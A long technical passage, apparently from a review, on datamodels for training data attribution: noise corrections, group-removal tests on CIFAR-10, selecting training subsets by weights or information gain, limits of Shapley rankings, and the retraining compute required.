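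Training more models on each subset reduces this bias, but at a fixed budget it leaves fewer subsets for estimating the correlation. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* describes a correction that takes less compute, based on one that Charles Spearman proposed in 1904. Seed noise inflates the variance of the outputs but, on average, does not change their covariance with the predictions. One can measure the inflation by training at least two models on each subset and checking how much their outputs differ.

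If the subset variance is 1 and the seed variance is 3.43, averages of two runs have a variance of 1 + 3.43/2, or 2.715. One finds the extra 1.715 from the disagreement between the paired runs and subtracts it before recalculating the correlation. This multiplies the correlation by √2.715, so a measured value of 0.30 becomes 0.49.

With plain averaging, the proven bound on the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of runs, even with the best number of seeds, so halving the bound takes eight times as many runs. With the correction, the bound shrinks with the square root, so halving it takes four times as many. On CIFAR-10, the correction with two seeds per subset largely removed a bias that remained even after averaging 20. To compare a new method with published five-seed scores, researchers can add the expected amount of noise back in. Estimating a five-seed score from two seeds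 gave the same accuracy with two to five times fewer retraining runs.

A small number of subsets causes another bias. The expected Spearman correlation from M subsets differs from the true value ρ by 3(τ − ρ)/(M + 1). τ is Kendall's correlation, the share of pairs of subsets that the method orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. It is usually closer to zero than ρ, so the measured score is usually too low. For normally distributed data with an ordinary correlation of 0.5, ρ is 0.48 and τ is 0.33, so the bias is −0.09 with four subsets but only −0.004 with 100. Averaging over thousands of targets reduces the random error but not this bias.

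Wassily Hoeffding gave an unbiased estimate in 1948, which is ((M + 1)ρ̂ − 3τ̂)/(M − 2), where ρ̂ and τ̂ are the measured correlations. It is right only on average. In the example with five subsets, ρ̂ is 0.8 and τ̂ is 0.6, so the formula gives a perfect 1.0 to a method that put two of the ten pairs in the wrong order. Over 2,000 CIFAR-10 targets it worked much better. With 32 subsets it was as accurate as the ordinary score with 96, and with only four its typical error was 3.2% of the score from all 300. (These figures come from outputs averaged over 40 seeds, so nobody should multiply them by the savings from the noise correction.)

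The noise correction applies to ordinary correlations, and converting the result to a rank correlation assumes that predictions and outputs follow a joint normal distribution. The average discrepancy was below 0.006 in all 220 settings tested and was largest for the GPT-2 model.

### Why a linear fit works

A linear datamodel can predict accurately on random subsets only if the effects of training examples nearly add up. Saunshi and colleagues analysed when this happens by splitting the model's output into a constant, the sum of the separate effects of single examples, and the effects of interactions within pairs, triples and larger groups. If each example enters the subset independently, these parts are uncorrelated, and their average squares add up to the average square of the whole output. The best linear datamodel captures the constant and the separate effects exactly, so its mean squared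 error is the average square of the interaction part.

In the earlier example, either of two near-identical photographs is enough to raise the output from 0 to 1. With α = 0.5, the output has a variance of 0.1875. The photographs' separate effects account for 0.125 of this and their interaction for 0.0625, so a linear datamodel explains two-thirds of the variance.

The CIFAR-10 test described earlier measured the interactions from pairs of overlapping subsets. To make such a pair, draw a random subset and then a second one, keeping each example's status, in or out, with probability r and drawing it afresh otherwise. An interaction among k examples contributes to the agreement between the two outputs only if all k keep their status, which has probability r^k. The average product of the two outputs is therefore

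B₀ + B₁r + B₂r² + B₃r³ + …

where B₀ is the square of the constant, B₁ is the average square of the part from separate effects, and B₂ onwards belong to interactions. Saunshi and colleagues estimate this average at a few values of r, fit a curve, and subtract B₀ and B₁ from the total.

For an error of ε, this method takes on the order of 1/ε³ training runs regardless of the pool's size, while fitting a datamodel of N examples by least squares can take on the order of N/ε². It still took a lot of computation in practice: the CIFAR-10 test used 12,000 models for each of three values of r, with a pool of only 10,000 images. Estimates for the same images under two choices of r had a rank correlation of about 0.8, so some noise remained.

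The analysis also suggests why interactions might be small. Two large random subsets share many examples, so models trained on them should behave similarly on a test image. Saunshi and colleagues prove that if the average product of the two models' outputs at some r is a share s of the average squared output, interactions make up at most (1 − s)/(1 − r²) of the average squared output. With r = 0.05, s was above 0.9 for about 44% of the test images, so interactions make up at most about 10% for those images. But the interactions' share is also small for an output that hardly varies.

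A low mean squared error can be misleading, as with the ten near-identical photographs. At α = 0.5, only about one subset in 1,024 leaves out all ten, so the output is nearly always 1. A linear datamodel has a mean squared error of about 0.001, which looks excellent, but it explains only 1% of the variance and misses the drop in output when all ten are removed, as the earlier calculation showed.

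Saunshi and colleagues give an upper limit on this kind of failure. The datamodel's error in predicting the average effect of deleting a group of g examples from random subsets is at most (1 − α)^(−g/2) times the square root of its mean squared error on random subsets. At α = 0.5 the multiplier is 32 for ten examples and about a million for 40. For the ten photographs, the error is 0.989, close to the limit of 0.995. Good predictions on random subsets therefore guarantee almost nothing about how well the datamodel predicts the effect of removing a chosen group, and only retraining can show how real networks behave.

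### Removing chosen groups

Ilyas and colleagues ran this test for 300 CIFAR-10 test images, 30 from each class, and for 100 images from Functional Map of the World (FMoW), their collection of satellite photographs. For each test image they chose groups of training images in five ways. They took the images with the highest datamodel weights, those with the lowest, and those that three other methods ranked as most relevant:

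- Influence functions, which they applied only to the network's last layer.
- TracIn, which estimates how far the training steps on an example reduced the loss on the target.
- Representation distance, which compares the internal features that a trained network computes for two images.

The groups ranged from 10 to 1,280 images on CIFAR-10 and from 10 to 640 on FMoW. For each group, Ilyas and colleagues removed the images from the full training set, trained 20 models on the rest (10 for groups chosen by the other methods on CIFAR-10) and averaged the margins. They subtracted this average from the average margin of models trained on all the data, and compared the difference with the sum of the group's weights.

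| | CIFAR-10 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|
| Subsampling fraction of the datamodels | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary (Pearson) correlation | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Rank (Spearman) correlation | 0.98 | 0.94 |

These are strong results, because the datamodels were fitted without any models trained on the full set or on a set that lacked a chosen group. The failure in the ten-photograph example is evidently not typical of CIFAR-10. As Ilyas and colleagues removed more training images, the margins of individual test images fell roughly as predicted.

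The correlations are limited evidence. They pool groups of very different sizes, and it is fairly easy to predict that removing 1,280 helpful images does more damage than removing 10. Pooling groups chosen by different methods did not inflate the correlations, which were even higher among groups chosen by any single method. Doubling every prediction would also leave a correlation unchanged, so the correlations show that the datamodels order the effects well, but not that they predict their sizes accurately.

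### How few images a prediction depends on

Ilyas and colleagues then used the weights to search for each test image's data support, the smallest group of training images whose removal would make models misclassify it. They counted an image as misclassified if its average margin was below zero. There are too many possible groups to check them all, so for each group size they took the training images with the highest weights in a linear datamodel as the candidate.

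The researchers removed the 10, 20, 40 and so on up to 1,280 highest-weighted training images, trained 20 models each time, and interpolated to estimate how many removals would bring the average margin to zero. When they retrained without that many images, only 67% of the test images were misclassified. Removing 20% more raised this to 92%, so they included the extra 20% in their estimates. For those 92%, the estimate is an upper limit, because removing a smaller group of training images might also cause the misclassification.

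About half of the CIFAR-10 test images were each misclassified after a specific 0.4% of the training set was removed. Ilyas and colleagues put the number of removed images at "less than 200" in their introduction, which matches the 0.4%, but at 250 or less in their results, which would be 0.5%. They don't explain the difference, though the extra 20% could account for most of it. Either number is small compared with the 5,000 training images in each class. For a fifth of the test images, removing fewer than 40 training images was enough.

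Changing training images' labels affects predictions even more than removing the images. For half of the test images, relabeling 35 chosen training images as the most likely wrong class was enough to flip the prediction.

The other attribution methods were much worse at finding these groups. Even with the best of them, it took more than 600 removals per image to make the model misclassify a fifth of the test images, and retraining confirmed the estimates for only 60% of the images. Of the three methods, TracIn found the most damaging groups, followed by representation distance. These methods need far fewer trained models than a datamodel does, but that alone doesn't explain the gap, because averaging representation distance over 1,000 models gave no noticeable improvement. The comparison is from 2022, and newer gradient methods predict retraining much better.

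Once the datamodels exist, one can roughly estimate a test image's data support without further training, by adding up the weights from the largest down until the sum exceeds the image's average margin. Ilyas and colleagues found that the number of training images counted this way correlates highly with the estimates from retraining.

### Stress tests

Ilyas and colleagues also looked for cases where the predictions would fail. They removed up to 10,240 of the highest-weighted images, about 20% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The real changes scattered more widely around the predictions, but the overall correlation remained high.

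They also removed up to 2,560 random images with a weight of zero, and the margin hardly changed, as predicted. This makes it less likely that LASSO discards small real effects that add up. When they removed images that TracIn or influence functions rated as harmful to the target, the correlation fell but stayed high. The effects in this test were much smaller and so harder to predict.

In another test, they removed a chosen group of examples and then trained on random halves of the rest, which made the training sets more like those used to fit the datamodels. The datamodels predicted the effects of these removals too, so their success does not depend on starting from one particular training set.

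Finally, they repeated the group removals with ResNet-18, a deeper network, while keeping the datamodels fitted to ResNet-9. The predictions were somewhat worse but still accurate. This suggests that influences estimated on a small model may be useful for a larger one, although both networks belong to the same family and were trained on the same images with the same settings.

A subset chosen by weight differs from a random subset far more than most of these training sets do. A random half of CIFAR-10 contains about 640 of any given 1,280 images, with a standard deviation of 18, so a half with none of them is 36 standard deviations from the average. A half with none of a given 10,240 images is 113 standard deviations from the average. If someone keeps the 25,000 images with the highest weights, the selected half contains all of them, while a random half would contain about 12,500, with a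 standard deviation of 56. The selected half is therefore 224 standard deviations from the average.

The group removals also kept at least four-fifths of the training set, so a removed image often had substitutes. But selection may discard half of the pool or much more. The prediction for a selected subset will also tend to be too high, because choosing the examples with the largest weights favours those whose weights were overestimated by chance.

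## Turning weights into a training subset

*DsDm* treats choosing training data as an optimisation problem. Given a task and a number k, the goal is to find the subset S of k examples from the candidate pool with the lowest L(S), where L(S) is the expected loss on examples of the task after training on S.

Training on a subset S gives an estimate of L(S), but there are far too many subsets to try them all. There are 17 trillion ways to choose 10 examples from a pool of 100, and about 10^15,049 ways to choose half of CIFAR-10. Neural networks also have no usable formula for the loss in terms of the training set, so one can't minimise the loss directly.

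### Sorting instead of searching

A linear datamodel turns the search into a sort. Take n target examples from the task and fit a datamodel of the loss for each. If wᵢⱼ is the weight of training example j for target i, and bᵢ is that target's constant, the predicted average loss after training on S is

(1/n) Σᵢ (bᵢ + Σ_{j in S} wᵢⱼ) = b̄ + Σ_{j in S} w̄ⱼ

where b̄ is the average constant and w̄ⱼ is the average weight of example j over the targets. The constant is the same for every subset, and each example adds its own w̄ⱼ whatever else is in S. The lowest predicted loss therefore comes from the k examples with the lowest average weights. (With margins, one keeps the highest.)

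Here is an invented pool of five with two targets that disagree about example C:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for target 1 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Weight for target 2 | −0.3 | −0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Average | −0.4 | −0.35 | −0.1 | −0.15 | 0.15 |

For k = 3, the rule keeps A, B and D, which are predicted to lower the average loss by 0.9. It leaves out C, the most useful example for target 1, because C harms target 2, while D helps both targets a little. Keeping C instead of D would lower the loss by 1.4 on target 1 but only 0.3 on target 2, an average of 0.85.

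Averaging suits some tasks better than others. *STRIDE* (2026) ranks the pool separately for each target and favours examples that rank near the top for at least one of them, which would bring C back in. Its rationale is that different instructions to a language model may depend on different parts of the training set, so averaging could give low scores to examples that only a few targets need.

The weights don't determine how large k should be. Their overall level is arbitrary when all the random subsets have the same size, so a negative weight doesn't mean that adding the example is better than leaving it out and training on one fewer example.

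### Redundant and missing examples

The sort finds the subset that exactly minimizes the predicted loss, but the prediction ignores redundancy. With the ten duplicates from the earlier calculation, the rule may keep every copy if the subsampling fraction α was low. If α was 0.5 or higher, it may drop every copy, even though the target needs one.

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) reports how redundancy can affect a selection from pools of 5,000 images of handwritten digits or clothing. Subsets chosen by ordinary influence scores gave a higher test loss after retraining than random subsets, and the small ones came almost entirely from a few classes. Adding a term that penalises redundant candidates made the mix of classes as even as in a random subset. The scores came from influence functions rather than from regression on retrained models, but the top-k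 rule adds up datamodel weights in the same way.

This failure is easy to spot before training by counting the classes and near-duplicates in the chosen subset. Class quotas help when the data has classes. Merging near-duplicates into a single entry of the inclusion vector before fitting also helps, because the group then gets one weight instead of having its effect split among the copies. Neither remedy works for redundancy that people can't recognise by looking at the data.

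### When a ranking can find the best subset

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, asked why selecting data by Shapley value beats random selection in some studies and not in others. In their example, three clients can each supply training data, and the test set is drawn equally from three sources. In one case, each client has data from a different source, so any two clients give an accuracy of 2/3. In another case, clients 1 and 2 have the same data, from two of the sources, and client 3 has data from the third. Clients 1 and 2 together reach only 2/3, but client 3 with either of them reaches 1. Every client has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both cases, so the values can't show which pair to choose.

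They prove that this problem is general. For any list of Shapley values and any two subsets, there are two functions from subsets to performance that both produce those values but rank the two subsets in opposite orders. The n values summarise 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, one for each non-empty subset, and lose information needed to rank the subsets. In the worst case, comparing subsets by their Shapley values alone is therefore no better than guessing.

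The proof also covers leave-one-out scores and the Banzhaf value, which is an example's average effect when all subsets of the other examples are equally likely. That is precisely the least-squares weight in a linear datamodel with independent inclusion and α = 0.5, so the result carries over to datamodel weights. For other values of α, the client example with the duplicated data works out as follows:

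| α | Weight of clients 1 and 2 | Weight of client 3 | Pair with the highest weights | Its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 each | 0.33 | 1 and 2 | 2/3 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 each | 0.33 | All pairs tie | 2/3 or 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.17 each | 0.33 | 3 with either 1 or 2 | 1 |

A high α gives the right answer here only because there are two copies rather than ten.

A worst case over every possible function is weak evidence about the functions that real training produces. Wang and colleagues also identify conditions under which the ranking is optimal. One is that performance depends on a sum of fixed contributions from the examples, passed through any function that never decreases. A linear datamodel is the simplest case, but the condition also allows performance to level off as data accumulates.

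When each training example is included independently, the difference between the datamodel weights of examples i and j is the average change in output from having i instead of j in a random subset that contains exactly one of them. If i is at least as good as j in every such subset, its weight is at least as high. Selecting examples by weight can therefore give the best subset even when the datamodel's estimates of effect sizes are quite wrong.

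But the guarantee doesn't carry over to averages over targets, which selection nearly always uses. In the case with duplicated data, performance on each source alone meets the condition because it depends only on whether at least one suitable client is present, but the average over the three sources does not. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) addresses this by splitting the objective into simpler functions on which Shapley values behave well, and drops the top-k rule.

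The ranking is also optimal for separating good data from bad when replacing a bad example with a clean one never hurts. If k equals the number of clean examples, the top k are then the clean ones. In experiments with logistic regression, Wang and colleagues found that selecting by Shapley value from clean datasets did about as well as an average random subset, and sometimes worse. It did much worse than the best of 50,000 random subsets. When they flipped a large share of the labels, it roughly matched or beat the best random subset. So additive scores may be much better at removing bad examples than at choosing among good ones.

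To predict whether the ranking will work, they also propose fitting a function of the favourable kind to the outputs on random subsets and checking how much variance it leaves unexplained. Across versions of each dataset with different amounts of label noise, selection worked better when the fit was better. When the fit was poor, selection sometimes worked and sometimes didn't. Anyone with a datamodel already has the training runs for this check. In the client example at α = 0.5, the weights can't distinguish the case where all three clients' data differ from the case where two clients hold the same data, but a linear datamodel explains all the variance in the first case and 75% in the second.

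### Leaving the region where the datamodel was fitted

A subset of top-ranked examples is unlike anything in the regression data, as the figure of 224 standard deviations for half of CIFAR-10 showed. The weights measure what an example adds to a random mix, and selection changes the mix. Suppose that photographs of ships are scarce in the pool and therefore have high weights. Once a subset contains all of them, another ship would add little and a dog might add a lot, but the weights don't change. To detect the problem, one can retrain on the selected subset and compare the actual loss with the predicted loss. If the gap is much larger than for random subsets, either the datamodel is extrapolating badly or the weights are noisy.

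A simple precaution is to keep part of the selection random. In *Train on Validation (ToV)*, Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2025) first train a model on a random part of the pool, then train it briefly on examples of the target task. They score each candidate by how much the model's loss on it changes during the second step. In their theory, a score estimates what the candidate would add to the random part. In their main experiments, half of each selection is top-scored and the other half comes from that same random part. They do this for diversity, but it also keeps the final training set closer to the one in which the scores were estimated.

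Even with this precaution, the selection can be far from a typical random subset. Suppose a 25,000-image CIFAR-10 selection consists of the 12,500 top-weighted images and 12,500 chosen at random from the rest. A random half of the pool would contain about 6,250 of the top-weighted images, with a standard deviation of 48, so a selection containing all 12,500 is at least 129 standard deviations from the average. Another option is to select in stages, discarding a small part of the pool each time and fitting a new datamodel to what is left, but every stage needs a new set of retraining runs.

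### Choosing on noisy weights

To see how much a selection suffers from favouring overestimated weights, imagine a pool of 1,000 examples whose true contributions to the margin add up and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. We estimate each with some normally distributed noise and keep the top 100. The expected gains over an average subset of 100 are:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Predicted gain | Real gain |
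|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| 0.05 | 19.6 | 15.7 |
| 0.1 | 24.8 | 12.4 |
| 0.2 | 39.2 | 7.8 |

The predicted gain rises as the weight estimates get noisier, so a large predicted gain is not evidence of a good selection. When the noise is as large as the true variation in the weights, the selection still achieves 71% of the achievable gain. Halving the noise would raise this to 89%, but would take about four times as many retraining runs.

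Splitting the runs in half avoids overestimating the gain from the chosen subset. One datamodel, fitted to the first half, is used to choose the subset, and another, fitted to the second half, is used to predict its gain. The second datamodel's errors didn't affect the choice, so they don't inflate the prediction. Splitting doesn't improve the subset, though, and it leaves each datamodel with only half the data. Comparing the two datamodels' rankings of the training examples also shows how much of the selection is due to chance. If their top k examples overlap little, most of the choices near the cut-off are arbitrary.

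Near-duplicates add to the instability, because which copy ranks higher depends on noise. *SCARV* (2026) adjusts the ranking after scoring to make it more stable when the data is redundant and training is noisy. Statisticians face the same problem when they pick winners from noisy scores. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) replaces the strict top-k rule with a randomised one, in which subsets with higher total scores are more likely to be picked.

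### Behaviour outside the targets

The average weight measures an example's effect only on the target inputs. In the pool of five, example A has the best average, so the rule would keep it even if it badly hurt a third task that nobody measured. Reading the selected examples may not help much, because useful data can look like nonsense. The text selected for two of the four tasks in *DsDm* often did, yet it trained the best models for those tasks.

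*DsDm* recommends choosing targets that resemble the tasks the model will be used for. It also splits each task's examples into one part for selecting data and another for testing, so that the subset can't do well merely by suiting the examples used to select it.

Datamodels allow a further check that takes fairly little extra compute, because the retrained models already exist. One can record those models' outputs on many inputs outside the task, fit a datamodel for each input, and add up the selected examples' weights in each one. A large predicted loss on some of these inputs is a warning, and one can then add them to the targets. The check covers only recorded behaviour, and its predictions are subject to the same errors as the selection itself.

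### Datamodels that include interactions

One way to handle redundancy is to fit a datamodel that can represent it. In the tensor-network datamodels of Heidari and colleagues, from October 2026, the simpler version predicts the output as a sum of R products:

g(S) = Σᵣ Πⱼ (aᵣⱼ + bᵣⱼzⱼ)

where zⱼ is 1 if group j of the training data is in the subset and 0 if not, and the regression estimates the numbers a and b. Each group contributes a factor to every product, so its effect depends on which other groups are present. Ten interchangeable copies need only two products, because the output is 1 − (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)…(1 − z₁₀). With d groups there are 2dR numbers to estimate, compared with 2ᵈ possible subsets. Another version, the tensor train, multiplies a chain of small matrices, one for each group.

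The selection experiments used 12 or 24 groups of training data rather than thousands of single examples. Small transformers learned relations such as "add 4" from separate groups and then had to chain three relations together. Several groups taught the same relation, so a good subset had to cover every required relation without wasting places on copies. Heidari and colleagues ranked whole subsets by predicted output and checked whether the top one was complete, for ten different chains of relations:

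| Datamodel | 12 groups, keep 4 (177 runs) | 24 groups, keep 3 (512 runs) | 24 groups, keep 3 (1,024 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 65% | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Polynomial with pairs and triples | 100% | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Sum of products | 85% | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Tensor train | 100% | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Random choice | 5% | – | – |

Modelling interactions helped, but the tensor networks did no better than an ordinary polynomial. When the number of runs increased from 512 to 1,024, the tensor train's error on new random subsets fell from 19% of the variance to 7%, the lowest of any method, but its selections got worse. The polynomial's error was still 34%, yet all its choices were complete. The 24-group selections come from a single training seed, so the difference between 8 and 10 may be chance. The problem of noisy winners may also explain it, since the top-ranked subset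 is the most likely to have too high a prediction.

The gain from modelling interactions mostly disappears if one converts the datamodel back into one score per group. Keeping the three groups with the highest Shapley values, computed from the same 12-group datamodels, gave a complete subset 40% of the time for the tensor train and 35% for the linear datamodel. (This is a harder test than keeping four, because there is no spare place.)

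Without a single score for each example, one can no longer choose a subset by sorting. With 12 or 24 groups, one can instead predict the output of every candidate subset, since there are only 495 ways to keep four groups out of 12 and 2,024 ways to keep three out of 24. With 50,000 individual images, there are too many subsets to check, so one would have to search, for instance by adding one example at a time. The method also still requires training hundreds of models from scratch for a pool of at most 24 groups.

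### Choosing examples one at a time

Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, published in April, avoid the retraining and work with single examples. They approximate one trained network by a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty along with each prediction. Two inputs count as related if changing the network's parameters would affect its outputs on both in similar ways. The method then builds the subset step by step, each time adding the example that most reduces the uncertainty about the target. A candidate's score is

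c²/(σ² + v)

where c is its covariance with the target, v is its own variance and σ² is an assumed noise level. After each choice, the method recalculates c and v given the examples already in the subset.

Suppose two identical photographs each have a covariance of 0.8 with the target and a third, unrelated photograph has 0.5, with all variances at 1 and σ² = 0.1. The identical photographs both start with a score of 0.58, and the third with 0.23. Once one of the pair is in the subset, its copy's score drops to 0.03, so the third photograph is chosen next. The top-k rule would have taken both copies. For a single target, choosing step by step is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the greatest possible reduction in uncertainty, measured as information. This guarantee applies to the approximation and does not cover the accuracy of a retrained network.

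They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 training images as candidates and 500 test images as targets, and measured accuracy on the remaining test images:

| Selection method | 500 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 35.3% | 44.2% |
| Random | 30.8% | 40.8% |
| Influence functions, top k | 23.2% | |
| TRAK, top k | 15.7% | |

All four additive methods that Tailor and colleagues tried did worse than random selection. Much of the damage came from unbalanced classes. Equal quotas for each class improved these methods substantially, but they still did worse than information gain. The comparison is somewhat unfair to TRAK, because Tailor and colleagues computed its scores from one model, while TRAK normally averages over several. The subsets are also at most a tenth of the training set, and variety probably matters most at such small sizes.

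Scoring needs no retrained models, only the gradients of one trained network, which take about as much computation as one extra pass through the training data. Tuning σ² adds some trials on small subsets. But the score squares the covariance, so it doesn't distinguish examples that help the target from ones that harm it. This hardly matters on CIFAR-10, which has few bad examples. Separating helpful from harmful examples is the one thing additive scores do well, and losing that ability could matter in a pool scraped from the web.

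### Testing a selection

None of these checks replaces training on the result. The basic test is to train on three subsets of equal size, namely the selected examples, a random draw and the worst-ranked examples, with the same number of training steps for each. The worst-ranked subset is useful because it separates different reasons for a disappointing selection:

| Selected subset | Worst-ranked subset | Likely explanation |
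|---|---|---|
| Better than random | Worse than random | The ranking is informative at both ends |
| Same as random | Worse than random | The ranking finds bad data but can't pick out the best |
| Worse than random | Worse than random | Both subsets lack variety |
| Same as random | Same as random | The weights are mostly noise, or the choice of data matters little |

Each comparison needs several seeds, and the random subset needs several draws, because one lucky draw can make the selected data look bad. *DsDm* trained ten models on random data to show the range of results. For one of its tasks, answering questions about a passage, the examples ranked worst often contained questions and answers, which most people would have kept. Training on these low-ranked examples gave a worse model than training on random text.

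## What the retraining costs

Testing a selection takes a few dozen training runs, but fitting the datamodel behind it can take hundreds of thousands.

### The runs behind the 2022 datamodels

Ilyas and colleagues trained a separate set of models for each subsampling fraction α. The table gives the number of models, m, and the number of trainings on the full dataset that would have used the same compute. The second number is α·m, assuming that training on half of the data takes half as long.

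| α | CIFAR-10 models | In full-data trainings | FMoW models | In full-data trainings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,500,000 | 150,000 | – | – |
| 0.2 | 750,000 | 150,000 | 375,000 | 75,000 |
| 0.5 | 300,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 | 75,000 |
| 0.75 | 600,000 | 450,000 | 300,000 | 225,000 |
| Total | 3,150,000 | 900,000 | 825,000 | 375,000 |

The total is nearly four million networks, not counting the 10,000 evaluation models for each setting.

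This was feasible only because the networks are tiny. Training ResNet-9 on half of CIFAR-10 takes 17 seconds on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), and a machine with eight of them trains 40,000 such models a day. The 300,000 models for α = 0.5 take about 1,400 GPU-hours, or 7.5 days on that machine. At the same speed, training once on all of CIFAR-10 takes about 34 seconds, so finding the better half this way takes 150,000 times as much compute as training on the full dataset.

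Checking the weights required training more models. The data-support estimates alone required another 48,000 (20 for each of eight group sizes, for each of 300 test images), all trained on nearly the full dataset.

Fitting the regressions was also a problem at first. For α = 0.5, the inclusion vectors form a table with 300,000 rows and 50,000 columns, which takes up about 60 gigabytes. Each of up to 60,000 targets needed 100 fits to try different penalty strengths and then a final refit, or about six million fits in total. Standard regression packages ran out of memory or did not finish in a reasonable time. An existing GPU program took several GPU-hours to fit a single datamodel. Even at two GPU-hours each, 60,000 datamodels would have taken 120,000 GPU-hours, about 85 times as many as training the models. Ilyas and colleagues wrote their own solver, which fits the datamodels for the whole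 test set in one pass because they all have the same inclusion vectors. It cut the time by a factor of about 10,000, so most of the compute then went to retraining.

### How the error shrinks with more runs

The difference of means for a single training example shows why m has to be so large. With α = 0.5, half of the m runs include the example and half leave it out. Let σ be the standard deviation of the output from run to run. It includes the seed noise and the effect of all the other examples entering and leaving the subset. The average of m/2 outputs has a variance of 2σ²/m, and the difference between two such averages has a variance of 4σ²/m. The standard error is therefore

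2σ/√m

For an effect of size δ to be z standard errors away from zero, the number of runs must be

m = 4z²σ²/δ²

Suppose σ is 1 and including a photograph raises the margin by 0.01. With z = 3, detecting this effect takes 4 × 9/0.0001, or 360,000, runs. Detecting an effect of 0.005 takes 1.44 million.

Three standard errors is a lenient threshold for a large pool. If 50,000 photographs had no effect, about 135 of them would still appear to have an effect of at least three standard errors, in one direction or the other. In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) prove that when each example enters independently with probability 1/2, on the order of log(n)/ε² runs are enough to get every one of n estimates within ε of its true value with high probability. Going from 50,000 examples to 50 million raises that number by less than two-thirds. But to keep the combined error of all the estimates (the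 square root of the sum of their squared errors) below ε, their bound is on the order of n·log(n)/ε² runs. The combined error matters more for choosing data, which depends on thousands of small weights.

For other values of α, the variance of the difference is σ²/(α(1 − α)m). If σ is the same at every α, the example with an effect of 0.01 works out as follows:

| α | Runs needed | In full-data trainings |
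|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.5 | 360,000 | 180,000 |
| 0.75 | 480,000 | 360,000 |

Training on small subsets takes more runs but less compute. However, the resulting datamodels describe much less accurate models, as the CIFAR-10 accuracies at α = 0.1 showed.

Using the same random halves to estimate every example's effect is already efficient. Wang and Jia estimated how much individual CIFAR-10 images contribute to a network's accuracy, and repeated the estimates five times, changing only the training seeds. The average rank correlation between repetitions was 0.001 for leave-one-out scores, 0.038 for Shapley values, and 0.856 for Banzhaf values, which are the average effects in random halves.

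### Larger pools need more runs

A typical training example has less effect as the dataset grows. Covert, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning*, tested this with logistic regression, small neural networks and support vector machines. In one experiment, they measured how much adding each of 1,000 film reviews lowered the model's overall loss, at ten dataset sizes between 100 and 1,000. Each review's average effect closely followed c/kᵃ, where k is the dataset size and c and a are constants for that review. Across their experiments, a was often between 1 and 1.5.

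If a is 1, a pool ten times as large makes each effect a tenth of the size. By the formula for m, detecting it takes 100 times as many runs. Each run also trains on ten times as much data, so the compute grows by a factor of 1,000. With a = 1.5, the compute grows by a factor of 10,000. These factors are probably too high, because they assume σ stays the same. In a larger pool it matters less which random half a model trains on, so σ should fall somewhat. The effect on a single target may also shrink at a different rate from the one Covert and colleagues measured, which was for overall loss on small datasets.

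One can make a better estimate for CIFAR-10 from the noise measurements described earlier. For the median test image, the variance between seeds was 3.43 times the variance from the choice of subset, so the total variance was 4.43 times the variance from the choice of subset. If the effects of the d training images simply add up, an image with effect δ contributes about δ²/4 to the subset variance at α = 0.5. Taking δ as the root-mean-square effect, the subset variance is dδ²/4, and σ² is 4.43 times that. Putting this into the formula for m gives

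m = 4.43·z²·d

For 50,000 images, measuring a typical weight to three standard errors takes about two million runs. Choosing data doesn't require that much precision. In the earlier example of noisy selection, noise as large as the true variation in the weights (z = 1) still gave 71% of the achievable gain, which by this formula takes about 220,000 runs. Noise half as large (z = 2) gave 89%, which takes about 890,000. These figures are for a single target, weights estimated from the difference of means, and normally distributed effects.

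The formula implies that the difference of means from 100,000 runs should predict single outputs with a rank correlation of about 0.25. Ilyas and colleagues published a measured value of 0.213.

The number of runs therefore grows at least in proportion to the size of the pool if the ratio of seed noise to subset noise stays the same. This agrees with the worst case that Saunshi and colleagues give for least squares. If effects shrink as 1/d while the seed noise stays constant, the number of runs eventually grows with the square of the pool size. A pool ten times as large would need 10 to 100 times as many runs and 100 to 1,000 times as much compute. Saunshi and colleagues devised a test for linearity that avoids this growth, and *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) also uses it.

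### When only a few examples matter

LASSO's much lower requirement, on the order of k·log N runs, comes from a bound that Lin and colleagues prove. Up to a known scaling, the combined error of its weights is at most

C·√(k·log(N)/m)

where k is the number of examples with an effect, N is the size of the pool and C is a constant. The comparable bound for the difference of means was on the order of N·log N runs.

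The proof assumes that k is much smaller than N and that the penalty has the right strength. Each example must also enter the subset independently, with a probability that stays away from 0 and 1. Lin and colleagues expect the effects to be concentrated in few enough examples for corrupted data, which usually makes up a small part of the pool, and for predictions on unusual inputs, which often depend on a few training examples.

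The theory doesn't give a value for C, so experiments measured how many runs it took to find doctored training images. The number of runs was c·k·log₂N, where k is the number of doctored images and N is the size of the pool, with reported values of c between 8 and 48. With 10 doctored images in a pool of 4,960, about 980 runs were enough to find all of them. With 20 in a pool of about 50,000, about 2,500 runs found 59%.

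In the earlier experiment with 50 doctored images, c was 16 when the models were trained from scratch. At that rate, estimating a datamodel for a prediction that depends on 250 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images would take about 62,000 runs, and one that depends on 1,200 would take about 300,000. Both figures are probably too low, because the doctored images had a strong effect on their targets and weaker effects take more runs to separate from noise.

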